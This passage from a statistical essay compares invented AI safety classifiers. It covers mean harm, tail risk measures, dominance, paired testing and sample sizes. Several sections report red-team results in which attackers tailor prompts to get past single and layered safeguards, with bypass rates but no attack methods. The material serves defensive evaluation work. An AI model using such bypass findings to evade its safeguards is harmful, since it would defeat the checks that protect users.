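Ranking by mean harm also lets several teams decide separately without working against one another. Suppose instead that three teams with independent losses each choose the option with the lower 70% quantile of loss. The first two teams each choose between a sure loss of 1 and a 30% chance of losing 10. The gamble's quantile is 0, so both teams take it. The third team chooses between a sure loss of 5 and a 31% chance of losing 6. That gamble's quantile is 6, so the team takes the sure loss.

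The company's total loss is then 5, 15 or 25. If every team had chosen the other option, the total would have been 8 with a probability of 31%, and 2 otherwise. The rejected combination first-order dominates the chosen one.

Rabin and Weizsäcker, in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, show that people who judge their decisions one at a time can make the same kind of mistake, unless their aversion to risk has a special constant form. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021), in *Monotone Additive Statistics*, identify the criteria that rule it out. All the teams must use the same summary, which must respect first-order dominance and add up across independent losses. For bounded losses, the only such summaries are the exponential averages

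(1/a) × log(average of e^(aL)),

their limits, and weighted averages of all these. The mean is the limit as a approaches 0, and the largest and smallest possible losses are the limits at the two extremes. CVaR and the quantiles between the extremes are not on the list. If losses can be unbounded but have finite moments (averages of their powers), the mean is the only summary left, as Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, proved.

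An exponential average can rank A first, but only by changing the severity weights. For losses on single inputs, it gives the same ranking as the mean of e^(aL), which is a mean with a steeper severity scale. A moves ahead of B when a exceeds about 0.0078, the value at which one severe harm counts as much as 151 minor ones.

Limits on how often each size of harm may occur also give inconsistent results when systems are combined. Safety engineers draw FN-curves, which plot the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least n people, and may require the curve to stay at or below a line such as 1/n. In an example from *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023), one system kills 10 people once every ten years and another kills 100 people once a century. Each just meets its limit. Together they have 0.11 accidents a year that kill 10 or more, which is only 55%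 of their combined limit of 0.2, so two barely tolerable systems become comfortably tolerable when assessed as one. Expected deaths are one a year for each system and two a year for the pair. *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (Evans and Verlander, 1997) recommends minimizing average harm instead. Separate limits for minor, serious and severe harm can produce the same inconsistency in classifiers.

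### How other risks can turn a lower mean into dominance

Pomatto and colleagues' main theorem is another reason to use the mean. If B has a lower mean harm than A, then adding some independent background loss Z to both classifiers' losses makes B first-order dominate A. For these two classifiers, Z can be exponential with any mean above about 128.

The gap between the new exceedance curves at a threshold s is a weighted sum of the old gaps:

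P(L_A + Z > s) − P(L_B + Z > s) = ∫ (P(L_A > t) − P(L_B > t)) f(s − t) dt,

where f is the density of Z. If f is nearly flat over the range of possible losses, the right-hand side is close to a constant times the difference in mean harm, which favours B. The background also needs a thick tail. With normally distributed noise, B would still be worse than A at extremely high thresholds.

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) argues on this basis that dominance can give most of the same plausible advice as expected-value reasoning when background uncertainty is large enough. *Moment inequalities for higher-order (inverse) stochastic dominance* (2026) extends the theorem to weaker forms of dominance.

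This argument works best for small decisions. A background loss of 128 is over a thousand times A's mean harm per input. That may be realistic for one input among everything else a company does, but for a choice that covers a million inputs, the argument requires a far larger background loss.

### Break-even severity weights

Let a minor harm count as 1, a serious harm as s and a severe harm as v. Per million harmful inputs, A lets through 50,000 more minor harms and 1,000 more serious ones than B, while B lets through 400 more severe ones. B therefore has the lower mean harm when

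400v < 50,000 + 1,000s, or v < 125 + 2.5s.

With s = 10, the break-even weight is again 150. If a serious harm counts as 30 minor ones, it rises to 200. For C against A, the condition is v < 255 + 10s.

Averaging people's opinions may not settle which side of the line the true weight is on. Suppose half of a committee thinks a severe harm equals 50 minor ones, and the other half thinks it equals 400. The average is 225, which puts A ahead of B. But the members could just as well fix the severe harm at 100 and score the minor one. Half would then give it 2 and the other half 0.25, for an average of 1.125, which makes a severe harm equal to about 89 minor ones. If a serious harm still counts as ten minor ones, this puts B ahead. The committee would rank A and B in opposite orders from the same opinions, depending on which grade it held fixed. Only C's lead over B is unaffected, because it follows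 from dominance.

### When one flaw affects many inputs

The expected total is the sum of the average losses, whether or not the losses are independent, but independence keeps the actual total close to the expected one.

Suppose all of B's severe harms come from a single flaw. There is a 99% chance that nobody finds it during the next million harmful inputs, and a 1% chance that word spreads and it causes 40,000 severe harms. B's expected number of severe harms is still 400, and its expected total harm is still 80,000. The actual total will be about 40,000 if the flaw stays hidden and about 4,040,000 if word spreads. The 99% CVaR of total harm is now about 4 million for B, compared with 101,800 for A. An operator who minimizes expected harm should still choose B, but one who could not cope with the bad case has a reason to choose A that did not exist when inputs were independent.

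People disagree about whether to fear such concentrated losses. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, define catastrophe aversion as preferring the less spread-out of two distributions of deaths with the same mean, which is a form of second-order dominance. So a catastrophe-averse person would rather face N independent risks of one death each than a single risk of N deaths with the same probability as each of the smaller risks.

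Of the 19 survey results they list on choices of this kind, 13 indicate a preference for the more catastrophic option, three indicate catastrophe aversion, and three are mixed. But the choices were hypothetical, and the answers can depend on wording. In one experiment, 78% of people preferred a gamble to a sure loss when the options were described in terms of deaths, but 72% preferred the sure option when they were described in terms of lives saved. Such results describe how people answer surveys, and are weak evidence about what an operator ought to do.

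A known flaw can also change the inputs. If more people exploit it, severe harms become more common than in the test, and the mean measured there no longer applies. With the other shares unchanged, B's mean harm reaches A's when its share of severe harms rises from 0.04% to 0.06%, an increase of only 200 cases per million.

### Harms that do not add up

Some harms grow faster than the number of cases. Rheinberger and Treich discuss an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who compares a certainty of 200 deaths with a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths. The expected number of deaths is the same, but Sunstein would give priority to preventing the second, because losing 200 million people, about two-thirds of the US population when he wrote, would be more than a million times as bad as losing 200.

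An irreversible harm can have a similar effect on a classifier ranking. Suppose the first severe harm causes a one-off loss on top of its usual score of 100, perhaps because it permanently destroys something. Over a million harmful inputs, B is almost certain to incur this loss and A never does. B keeps its lead only if the loss is below 20,000, the difference between the expected totals. Over ten million inputs, the limit rises to 200,000, because B's advantage on lesser harms keeps growing but the one-off loss does not.

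The total harm from repeated failures can also be less than the sum of their separate scores. If every severe answer reveals the same dangerous information, the first may cause most of the harm. The important number is then the chance that at least one severe answer gets through. With 1,000 harmful inputs, this is 33% for B, 18% for C and zero for A. With a million, it is close to 100% for both B and C, so the choice between them has to depend on their other harms.

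### Keeping the worst result of N tries

Ranking by mean harm per input is also appropriate only if every harmful answer counts. A person looking for one especially harmful answer may send N inputs and use only the most harmful answer. The relevant loss is then the largest of the N losses.

If the tries are independent draws from the tested population, we can calculate its expected value by picking N random positions along the row of posts. The tallest of the chosen posts is the one furthest to the right. Its position is at most u only if all N positions are, which has probability u^N. The density of its position is therefore N·u^(N−1), and

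expected maximum = ∫ N·u^(N−1) Q(u) du, taken from u = 0 to 1.

These weights are never negative, average to 1 and never fall as u rises, so the expected maximum is a spectral risk measure. With N = 15, the weight is 15 at the top of the row, 7.3 at the 95% level and less than 0.001 at the median.

Cherny and Madan prove the corresponding result for gains, where the measure, which they call Alpha V@R, uses the expected minimum. They recommend it partly because it is easy to estimate by drawing N results, recording the worst, repeating this many times and averaging the recorded values. *New Measures for Performance Evaluation* (Cherny and Madan, 2009) builds measures of investment performance from this "stressed sampling". *Hedge Fund Performance* (Eberlein and Madan, 2009) applies them to hedge funds, asking how many draws a fund could face before its expected worst return stopped being positive.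 *An Integrated Approach to Importance Sampling and Machine Learning* (2024) lists the version for losses, which is the expected maximum.

For the three invented classifiers, the expected maximum is:

| Independent tries | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| 15 | 1.15 | 1.17 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 3.97 | 6.87 | 4.24 |
| 1,000 | 9.84 | 39.38 | 25.32 |

B is still slightly ahead of A at 14 tries and falls behind at 15. C stays ahead of A until about 79 tries. A's expected maximum cannot exceed 10, because A lets through nothing worse than a serious harm, while B's and C's keep rising towards 100.

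C has a lower expected maximum loss over N tries than B, for every N. The probability that all N losses are at most t is F(t)^N, where F is the classifier's distribution function. If C's distribution function is nowhere below B's, its Nth power is nowhere below B's Nth power, so C still dominates B after any number of tries. For the same reason, more tries never remove a crossing, so the curves for A and B still cross at a loss of 10.

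The ranking by second-order dominance also holds over repeated tries. D and E, the earlier pair with equal means, have expected maximum harms of 6.3 and 9.5 over 100 tries, so D still ranks better.

The argument for the mean still works here if we average over people instead of inputs. Suppose a million harmful inputs come from 10,000 people who each try 100 times and use only the worst result. The expected total harm is then about 39,700 with A and 68,700 with B. A causes less total harm if more than about 0.7% of people do this and the rest try once.

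Real attempts are rarely independent. A classifier that screens only inputs will usually block a repeated input every time or never, so any variation comes from the model's answers. Someone who learns from earlier failures may succeed more often than the formula predicts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use the same power formula for a related quantity, the chance that at least one of n new queries has a probability of harm above a given level. They also found that repeated sampling can change which of two models looks safer.

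### Does a tail criterion count disasters twice?

Expected utility theory ranks options by their average utility. Its supporters can reasonably reply to anyone who prefers A because of its tail that if severe harms deserve more weight, the severity scale should give them more. With a severe harm scored at 400, A has the lowest mean harm of the three classifiers, so CVaR isn't needed to justify preferring it. Stefánsson notes in *Catastrophic Risk* that someone who maximizes expected utility gives a catastrophe no special treatment beyond its effect on average utility.

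The theory has two common justifications. One is that following it should give better results in the long run, which is close to the argument from aggregation. The other is that it follows from principles of rational preference. Stefánsson also reports a proof by the philosopher Martin Peterson that aversion to catastrophes, defined as outcomes below some level of utility, violates principles even weaker than these.

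If the score of 100 already reflects the operator's aversion to severe harm, adding a tail criterion counts that aversion twice. CVaR at 99% covers only the worst 1% of outcomes, which includes all of A's severe harms but only a tenth of its minor ones (0.6 of 6 percentage points). A severe harm scored as 100 minor ones therefore affects the result as much as 1,000 of A's minor harms.

Whether this happens depends on how the operator chose the scores. If a committee chose 100 by deciding which risks it would accept, the scale already includes the committee's caution, and mean harm is the consistent criterion. But if the score estimates only the damage done, such as the number of people hurt or the cost of repair, it doesn't include any attitude to risk, and a tail criterion could add one without counting it twice. Even then, raising the score would usually be more transparent.

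The objection doesn't apply to the expected maximum when N describes how people actually behave. The expected maximum then measures how much harm they cause, and even a risk-neutral operator would use it. If the operator picks N = 100 only to be cautious, the objection applies as it does to CVaR.

Scoring inputs one at a time cannot account for aversion to many severe harms at once, even on a well-chosen scale. Whatever score we give B's severe harms, its mean harm per input is the same whether they are independent or all come from one flaw. An operator who cares about the difference has to apply the utility function to total harm. For example, suppose the badness of a year grows with the square of its total harm. B is then better than A if the inputs are independent, but more than 16 times as bad as A if there is a 1% chance that a shared flaw causes 40,000 severe harms.

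## What only paired results on the same inputs can show

None of the rankings of A, B and C so far depends on which inputs each classifier lets through. An evaluator could test each classifier on a separate random sample of harmful inputs and still compare their means, quantiles, CVaRs and exceedance curves. But an operator who replaces B with C may also want to know which inputs will now cause more harm, or how much harm would get past the two classifiers together. To answer those questions, the operator needs paired data, meaning the losses of both classifiers on the same inputs.

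### Marginal and joint distributions

The distribution of one classifier's loss, without regard to any other classifier, is its marginal distribution. The joint distribution of two classifiers' losses gives the share of inputs with each combination, such as no harm with B and serious harm with C. A joint distribution determines both marginals, but the marginals leave the joint distribution open. Here are two possibilities for B and C, per 10,000 harmful inputs:

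| Inputs that cause harm with | Full overlap | No overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both B and C | 112 | 0 |
| B only | 22 | 134 |
| C only | 0 | 112 |
| Neither | 9,866 | 9,754 |

In both columns, B causes harm on 134 inputs and C on 112, with the severities given earlier, so mean harm falls by 0.031 when C replaces B. With full overlap, C blocks 22 more inputs than B (10 minor harms, 10 serious ones and 2 severe ones). With no overlap, C blocks all 134 inputs on which B causes harm, but lets through 112 that B blocks.

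An operator who only wants to minimize total harm can ignore the difference, but it matters to one who has already checked that B blocks certain dangerous requests, because those checks may not hold for C. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls it a "negative flip" when an old model gets a case right and its replacement gets it wrong. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) illustrates the problem with two updates to a malware detector. Both produce the same net change in accuracy, but one causes negative flips in 1 case in 10 and the other in 3 in 10.

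### What dominance implies about individual inputs

According to a theorem usually credited to Strassen (1965), in *The Existence of Probability Measures with Given Marginals*, C dominates B exactly when we can match their losses so that C's loss is never the higher of the two. This is a much weaker guarantee than C being at least as safe as B on every input. Lindvall (1999) gives a direct proof in *On Strassen's Theorem on Stochastic Domination* and points out that the 1965 paper mentions the result only briefly, as a special case.

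If all losses lie on one scale, matching them by rank is enough. Harms that are only partly ordered can't all be ranked, but Strassen's theorem still guarantees a suitable matching if one classifier dominates the other.

Koperberg (2024), in *Couplings and Matchings*, shows that the version for finitely many outcomes is equivalent to Hall's marriage theorem, a result about pairing off two groups. Suppose we write C's 10,000 losses on one set of cards and B's on another. A card from C may be paired with any card from B with an equal or higher loss. By Hall's theorem, we can pair off all the cards if and only if every group of C's cards has at least as many acceptable partners, in total, as it has members.

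The acceptable partners of a group depend only on its lowest loss, so we need to check only the groups that contain all of C's cards at or above some loss. C has 2 severe cards to B's 4, 22 cards that are serious or worse to B's 34, and 112 cards with any harm to B's 134. These are the same comparisons that establish first-order dominance.

But the paired cards can come from different inputs. C may do worse than B on between 0 and 1.12% of the real inputs, as the table's two columns show.

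Lindvall adds that we can require X never to be worse and still get as many ties as any matching allows. For B and C, such a matching gives equal losses on 99.78% of inputs (the full-overlap column), while matching by rank gives equal losses on only 99.64%.

A dominant classifier can do worse than its rival on most individual inputs. Suppose that the harm let through on three inputs is 1, 10 and 0 for X, and 0, 1 and 100 for Y. X dominates Y because its sorted losses (0, 1, 10) are never higher than Y's (0, 1, 100) and the largest is lower. Yet X does worse on two of the three inputs, so a count of wins would rank Y first. This can't happen if both classifiers screen the same answers from the same AI system. An answer that gets past both then causes the same loss for each, so X can lose on more inputs than it wins only if it has the higher miss rate, which a dominant classifier can't have.

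### Bounds on the share of inputs made worse

Without paired data, we can still calculate the smallest and largest possible share of inputs on which B is worse than A. For the smallest, pick any threshold t. B's loss exceeds t on a share P(L_B > t) of inputs, and A's loss can exceed t on at most P(L_A > t) of them. On the rest, A's loss is at most t and B's is higher. So for every t,

share where B is worse ≥ P(L_B > t) − P(L_A > t).

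The right-hand side is largest for t between 10 and 100, where it is 0.04%. This minimum occurs if B's serious harms all fall on inputs where A also lets through serious harm, and B's minor harms on inputs where A lets through minor harm, so that only B's severe harms are worse than A's on the same inputs.

B can be worse than A only on inputs where B causes harm, so the share of inputs where B is worse is at most 1.34%. It reaches 1.34% if A causes no harm on any of those inputs, which is possible because A causes no harm on 93.6% of all inputs. The share is therefore between 0.04% and 1.34%.

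The same reasoning gives bounds for every possible switch:

| Switch | Smallest share made worse | Largest share made worse |
|---|---|---|
| From A to B | 0.04% | 1.34% |
| From A to C | 0.02% | 1.12% |
| From B to C | 0 | 1.12% |
| From C to B | 0.22% | 1.34% |
| From B to A | 5.06% | 6.40% |
| From C to A | 5.28% | 6.40% |

The smallest share is zero only when the new classifier dominates the old one. Koperberg also gives a version of Strassen's theorem for pairs without dominance. If no group of losses is short of acceptable partners by more than a share ε, there is a matching that fails on at most ε of the inputs. For B against A, only severe harms are short of acceptable partners, so the lower bound equals B's 0.04%.

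We can also ask how many inputs get worse by more than some amount d. That share is at least the largest value, over all t, of

P(L_B > t + d) − P(L_A > t),

or zero if this is never positive, and at most the smallest value of

P(L_B > t + d) + P(L_A < t).

With d = 50, both bounds are 0.04%, so the marginal distributions of A and B alone show that exactly 4 inputs in 10,000 get worse by more than 50, but not which ones.

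These are called Makarov bounds. In *Sharp Bounds on the Distribution of Treatment Effects and Their Statistical Inference*, Fan and Park (2009) trace them to a question from Andrey Kolmogorov about the sum of two random quantities whose individual distributions are known. Makarov answered it in 1981, and Williamson and Downs published the version for differences in 1990. Fan and Park also warn that the ordinary bootstrap can fail for estimating these bounds from samples, so they use a version that draws smaller resamples.

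### The same problem in medicine

Fan and Park were interested in the effects of medical treatments and social programmes. A randomized trial shows how patients fare with a treatment and how similar patients fare without it. But no patient is in both groups, so the trial gives the two marginal distributions without showing how each patient's outcome with treatment relates to their outcome without it.

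In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) calls the share of people made worse off the "fraction negatively affected". If 50% of visitors click with a website's old design and 50% click with the new one, the change may have affected nobody, or it may have stopped half of all visitors from clicking and persuaded the other half to start. Kallus proves that data of this kind almost never determine the fraction exactly, however large the trial.

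Evaluators of safety classifiers are in a better position because they can send the same input to both classifiers. When they can't say how many inputs had worse outcomes, it's usually because someone tested the classifiers on different inputs or published only the totals.

### Changes in a summary and summaries of the changes

The mean is the one familiar summary for which pairing makes no difference to the result. The average of L_B − L_A over all inputs equals B's mean minus A's mean under any joint distribution, because both calculations add and subtract the same losses. Quantiles and CVaR don't work this way. The table compares the difference between B's figure and A's with the same summary of the input-by-input changes, for two possible joint distributions:

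| Summary | B's figure minus A's | Changes, if losses match by rank | Changes, if harms never overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.020 | −0.020 | −0.020 |
| 95% quantile | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 99.7% quantile | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| CVaR at 99% | 3.06 | 3.60 | 7.66 |

If classifiers A and B never cause harm on the same input, replacing A with B increases harm by at least 10 on 0.34% of inputs. Comparing their 99.7% quantiles doesn't show this, because both are 10.

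Fan and Park show that a difference in quantiles equals the quantile of the differences if the losses match by rank and the gap between the two quantile curves rises with the quantile level. The 95% row shows why the second condition is necessary. B's post at that position is 1 lower than A's, but most other positions have no gap, so when we sort the changes by size, their 95% quantile is 0.

The two joint distributions in the table give the lowest and highest possible CVaR of the changes. The difference in CVaR can never exceed the CVaR of the changes, because CVaR is subadditive, and here it falls below the whole range. "CVaR rose by 3.06" therefore describes the two marginal distributions. It doesn't mean that the worst-affected 1% of inputs got worse by 3.06 on average, which would be false under every joint distribution.

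### Two classifiers in series

Operators often run classifiers in series, so that an input gets through only if every classifier lets it through. If two classifiers each miss 2% of harmful inputs, the pair still misses 2% when both miss the same inputs, but misses none when they never miss the same input. Two classifiers with miss rates p and q together miss at least p + q − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of p and q. These limits are a case of the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, which apply to any joint distribution with known marginals.

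If the misses were independent, the pair would miss 0.04%. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write the joint miss rate as

pq + ρ √(p(1 − p) q(1 − q)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two classifiers' misses. With two miss rates of 2%, this is 0.04% + 1.96% × ρ. Even a correlation of 0.1 raises the joint miss rate to about 0.24%, six times what independence would give.

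When paired data are missing, results by category can narrow the possible range for the share of harmful inputs that both classifiers miss. Suppose half of the harmful inputs concern fraud and half concern weapons. One classifier misses 3% of the fraud inputs and 1% of the weapons inputs, and the other has these rates reversed. Each misses 2% overall, so the overall rates only show that both miss between 0 and 2% of the inputs. The category rates lower the maximum to 1%, because in each category one of the classifiers misses only 1%. Kallus uses the same idea to tighten the bounds on the fraction negatively affected.

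False alarms behave in the opposite way. Two classifiers that each block 1% of harmless inputs will together block between 1% and 2% of them, and the total is lowest when they block the same ones. To compare the pair fairly with a single classifier that blocks 1% of harmless inputs, the operator may have to raise both thresholds, which lets more harmful inputs through.

The formula also assumes that both classifiers see the same input. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a stack of seven safeguards, some of which alter the prompt or how the model generates its answer. When each safeguard ran alone, 60 of 100 harmless prompts went unanswered under at least one of them. With all seven running together, 83 went unanswered, including 23 that the model had answered under every safeguard alone.

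High correlations also need checking. On 800 adversarial prompts, two of the safeguards had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked anything, so the model's own behaviour decided every result. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend running the unprotected model on the same inputs.

### How pairing reduces sampling error

Pairing doesn't change the expected difference in mean harm, but it can make the estimate more precise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the standard error from the differences on individual questions. Applied to B and C on n inputs, the variance of the estimated difference is

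(Var L_B + Var L_C − 2 Cov(L_B, L_C)) / n.

An unpaired analysis leaves out the covariance term. If the two variances are equal and the correlation is r, pairing multiplies the variance by 1 − r. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third at a correlation of 0.5, but the formula gives one half.)

With 10,000 harmful inputs, the standard error of the difference between B and C is 0.026 without pairing. If their harms overlap fully, pairing reduces it to 0.014. Unpaired results would need about three times as many inputs to match that. If their harms never overlap, pairing doesn't help.

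For yes-or-no results, the usual paired test is McNemar's. It ignores the inputs on which the two classifiers agree and compares how many inputs each classifier alone misses. If their miss rates are equal, each of these inputs is equally likely to have been missed by either classifier. Each classifier has the same miss rate in the full-overlap and no-overlap columns of the first table, but the test results differ. With full overlap, the count is 22 to 0, which would happen by chance less than once in a million tests. With no overlap, it is 134 to 112, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 18% of the time.

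Alotaibi and Ahmed used the test on a safeguard that queries the model several times with slightly altered copies of the prompt and takes a vote. In 43 of 300 pairs of attempts, only the attempt without the safeguard succeeded, and in 15, only the attempt with it did (p = 0.0003). The success rate fell by about 9 percentage points with the safeguard. Calculated from their figures, the standard error of that difference is about 3.7 points if the pairing is ignored and 2.5 points if it is used. The 300 pairs cover only 100 harmful requests, each attempted in three separate runs, so the test may overstate the evidence somewhat.

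Counting which classifier is worse on more inputs can mislead when losses are graded. A is worse than B on at least 5.06% of inputs and B is worse than A on at most 1.34%, so the count will favour B in any large enough sample, however bad the severe harms are. Running McNemar's test separately at each severity threshold is better, and it also tests the claims that make up first-order dominance.

The paired bootstrap works for any summary, including CVaR and the violation ratio. It resamples inputs rather than each classifier's losses separately, so the two losses for an input stay together. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, used it to compare two training runs of a language model on 500 software tasks. An unpaired bootstrap showed no meaningful difference. With pairing, the difference was 1.7 standard errors, and it rose to 3.5 when Wang also averaged each task's results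 over five successive versions of each model.

These calculations have to keep related inputs together. Miller found that accounting for questions about the same passage tripled the standard error on one reading test. Rewordings of a single harmful request pose the same problem, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles it by resampling each question together with all its paraphrases. To compare more than two models, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) combines pairing with a correction for the number of comparisons.

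### Shared answers and shared labels

Even when both classifiers get the same inputs, randomness in the AI system's answers can make one look worse by chance. Suppose an input has a 50% chance of drawing a harmful answer, and we test two identical copies of a classifier that lets it through. If the system generates a separate answer for each copy, the second will look worse than the first 25% of the time. If both classifiers guard the same system, evaluators can avoid this by generating each answer once, saving it and showing it to both.

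Setting the temperature to zero is not a reliable substitute. Alotaibi and Ahmed reran 700 prompts, always picking the most likely token, and 6.3% of the answers still changed, because batching prompts differently can change which of several nearly tied tokens is most likely.

If the classifiers guard different models, evaluators can run both models with the same random seed. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) shows that sharing the seed changes the joint distribution of the answers but not each model's marginal distribution. On standard benchmarks, the researchers reached the same conclusions this way with up to 75% fewer samples.

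The share of inputs made worse, however, depends on whether the models share a seed, even with unlimited data. Benz and colleagues found the same dependence in win rates based on pairwise comparisons, and proved that it can change the ranking of three or more models. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) makes the same point about pairwise judges. Evaluators who report how many inputs got worse should therefore say how they drew the answers. They can also compare each input's average loss over many answers, which doesn't depend on the seed. In either case, testing the system against itself shows how many changes arise by chance, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes such a test.

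Severity labels need similar care. When Alotaibi and Ahmed gave the same answer to the same judge model twice, the verdict on whether it was harmful changed in 4.7% of cases. Two classifiers that let through the same answer could therefore receive different losses. To prevent this, Alotaibi and Ahmed judged each distinct answer five times and used the majority verdict wherever that answer appeared.

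### When testers tailor inputs to each classifier

Skilled attackers adapt to the classifier they face, so realistic tests often use different prompts for each classifier. Testers may start from the same list of harmful requests but rewrite each request until it gets past a particular classifier. The results are then paired by request, not by input.

Such tests can still support a comparison of harm distributions over requests if the testers put the same effort into each classifier and count success in the same way, and if the judge makes similar errors on both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each produce harm half the time and a judge correctly labels 80% of the answers from each. The measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge overcounts harm for one system and undercounts it for the other. If the three conditions hold, means, quantiles and dominance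 have their usual meaning for requests. McNemar's test can also compare which requests got past each classifier, as in the example of 43 against 15.

Tailored tests don't show whether two classifiers would miss the same prompt, because one might block a prompt that gets past the other. They also don't predict how the two would perform in series. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested six of their safeguards separately with prompts tailored to each, 47% of requests got past all six. When they tailored prompts to the six running together, 57% got through. Four pairs of safeguards also did worse together than the separate tests implied, by 7 to 9 percentage points. Only testing the whole series can reliably show how it performs against adaptive attackers.

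Even a correlation between two safeguards' results across requests can mislead, because some requests are more likely to succeed than others whatever the safeguard. The results of two independent rounds of testing against the unprotected model had a correlation of 0.62, and none of the 21 pairs of safeguards had a correlation clearly above that.

Evaluators can get input-level pairs by pooling all the tailored prompts and running every classifier on the whole pool. The pool is biased against any classifier that contributed more than its share of successful prompts. This effect was small in Alotaibi and Ahmed's pool, where, excluding the strongest safeguard, prompts succeeded 71.7% of the time against the safeguard they were written for and 69.5% against the others. But most of those safeguards rarely intervened, so prompts had little to adapt to. With stronger classifiers, evaluators should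 report results separately for the prompts written for each classifier.

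## How much test data a tail comparison needs

Pairing makes a comparison more precise, but it can't reveal types of failure that don't occur in the test. B lets through severe harm on 0.04% of harmful inputs, so it has a 67% chance (0.9996^1000) of letting none through in a test of 1,000 independent harmful inputs. B's ten worst results would then typically be three serious harms and seven minor ones, which gives a CVaR at 99% of 3.7. A's CVaR would still be about 4.6, so B would rank first even on a tail average.

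### What a clean test can show

A failure with rate r is absent from a test of n independent inputs with probability (1 − r)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the test needs

n ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − r).

This comes to about 7,500 inputs for B's severe harms and 15,000 for C's. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) uses the same formula as a stopping rule. After that many consecutive trials without an event, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below r, but not that it is zero.

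If an event never occurs in n trials, the 95% upper limit for its rate is about 3/n. This shortcut, called the rule of three, works because log(0.05) is close to −3 and log(1 − r) is close to −r. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) with the seminal discussion of such zero counts.

If A lets through no severe harm in 1,000 inputs, its true rate of severe harm could still be 0.3%, more than seven times B's. That rate would add 0.3 to A's mean harm, which is otherwise 0.1, so a test of this size leaves the mean uncertain too. To show that A's rate is below 0.04%, evaluators need about 7,500 inputs with no severe harm let through.

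Rewordings of the same request don't count as independent inputs. If 7,500 inputs consist of 300 requests in 25 wordings each, and all the wordings of a request succeed or fail together, there are only 300 independent trials, and the upper limit is 1%.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) asks how far a test result should shift someone's belief between two possible failure rates. The shift depends on how likely the result is under each rate. A test of 1,000 inputs that finds no severe harms is 0.82 times as likely at B's severe-harm rate as at C's, so someone who thought the two rates equally likely should lower the probability of B's higher rate only from 50% to 45%. If the test instead finds exactly one severe harm, that probability should rise from 50% to 62%, so neither result is strong evidence for either rate.

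Common failures are far easier to rule out. Kaur calculates that if certification requires 299 prompts without a failure, a model with a 1% harm rate has less than a 5% chance of being wrongly certified.

A test that better separates safe systems from unsafe ones can help more than a larger test. For example, an attack procedure might succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe system and 10% of the time against a safe one. Kaur calculates that a single failed attack then gives as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 benchmark prompts that the system passes, if an unsafe system fails on 0.1% of those prompts and a safe one on 0.05%. A procedure that succeeds equally often against both gives no evidence, however high its success rate. Skilled attackers can therefore expose a weak classifier in few attempts, but their success rate doesn't measure what share of the whole harmful population gets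 through.

### Inputs needed to compare two classifiers

Comparing two rare failure rates takes more data than seeing one failure. For a difference d between two averages, an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level requires about

n = 7.85 × (sum of the two variances) / d²

inputs per classifier, if the classifiers are tested on separate samples. The table applies this to the invented classifiers. For severe harm with A and B, it uses exact counts instead, because A has no severe harms. For CVaR, the variances are those of the excess over the quantile, divided by (1 − p)².

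| Comparison | True values | Inputs per classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate, A and B | 6.4% and 1.34% | 220 |
| Severe harm, A and B | 0 and 0.04% | 20,000 |
| CVaR at 99%, A and B | 4.60 and 7.66 | 38,000 |
| Mean harm, B and C | 0.080 and 0.049 | 53,000 |
| Mean harm, A and B | 0.100 and 0.080 | 93,000 |
| Severe harm, B and C | 0.04% and 0.02% | 118,000 |

A few hundred prompts are enough to compare the miss rates of A and B, but not the other measures in the table. Comparing their mean harm takes more prompts than comparing their tail averages (CVaR). The same rare, severe harms make both estimates noisy, accounting for about 4.0 of B's variance of 4.3. But the difference in means is smaller and so harder to detect, because B's advantage on lesser harms cancels part of A's advantage on severe ones.

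Testing both classifiers on the same inputs can reduce these numbers. If C's severe harms all occur on inputs where B also has severe harms, about 40,000 shared inputs are enough for the last comparison. If their severe harms never overlap, the comparison still needs about 118,000.

### Confidence intervals for quantiles

A confidence interval for a quantile needs no assumption about the shape of the harm distribution. With 1,000 inputs and a continuous loss, the number of losses above the true 99% quantile has a binomial distribution with a mean of 10. This number has a 96% chance of being between 4 and 16. When it is in that range, the fourth-highest loss is above the quantile and the 17th-highest is not, so the interval between those two losses contains the quantile 96% of the time. When many losses are tied, the coverage is at least as high.

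A typical sample of 1,000 inputs for A contains 4 serious harms and 60 minor ones, so the interval runs from 1 to 10. With 10,000 inputs, the interval runs from roughly the 120th-highest loss to the 80th-highest. Such a sample has about 40 serious harms and 600 minor ones, so both ends are 1, the correct value.

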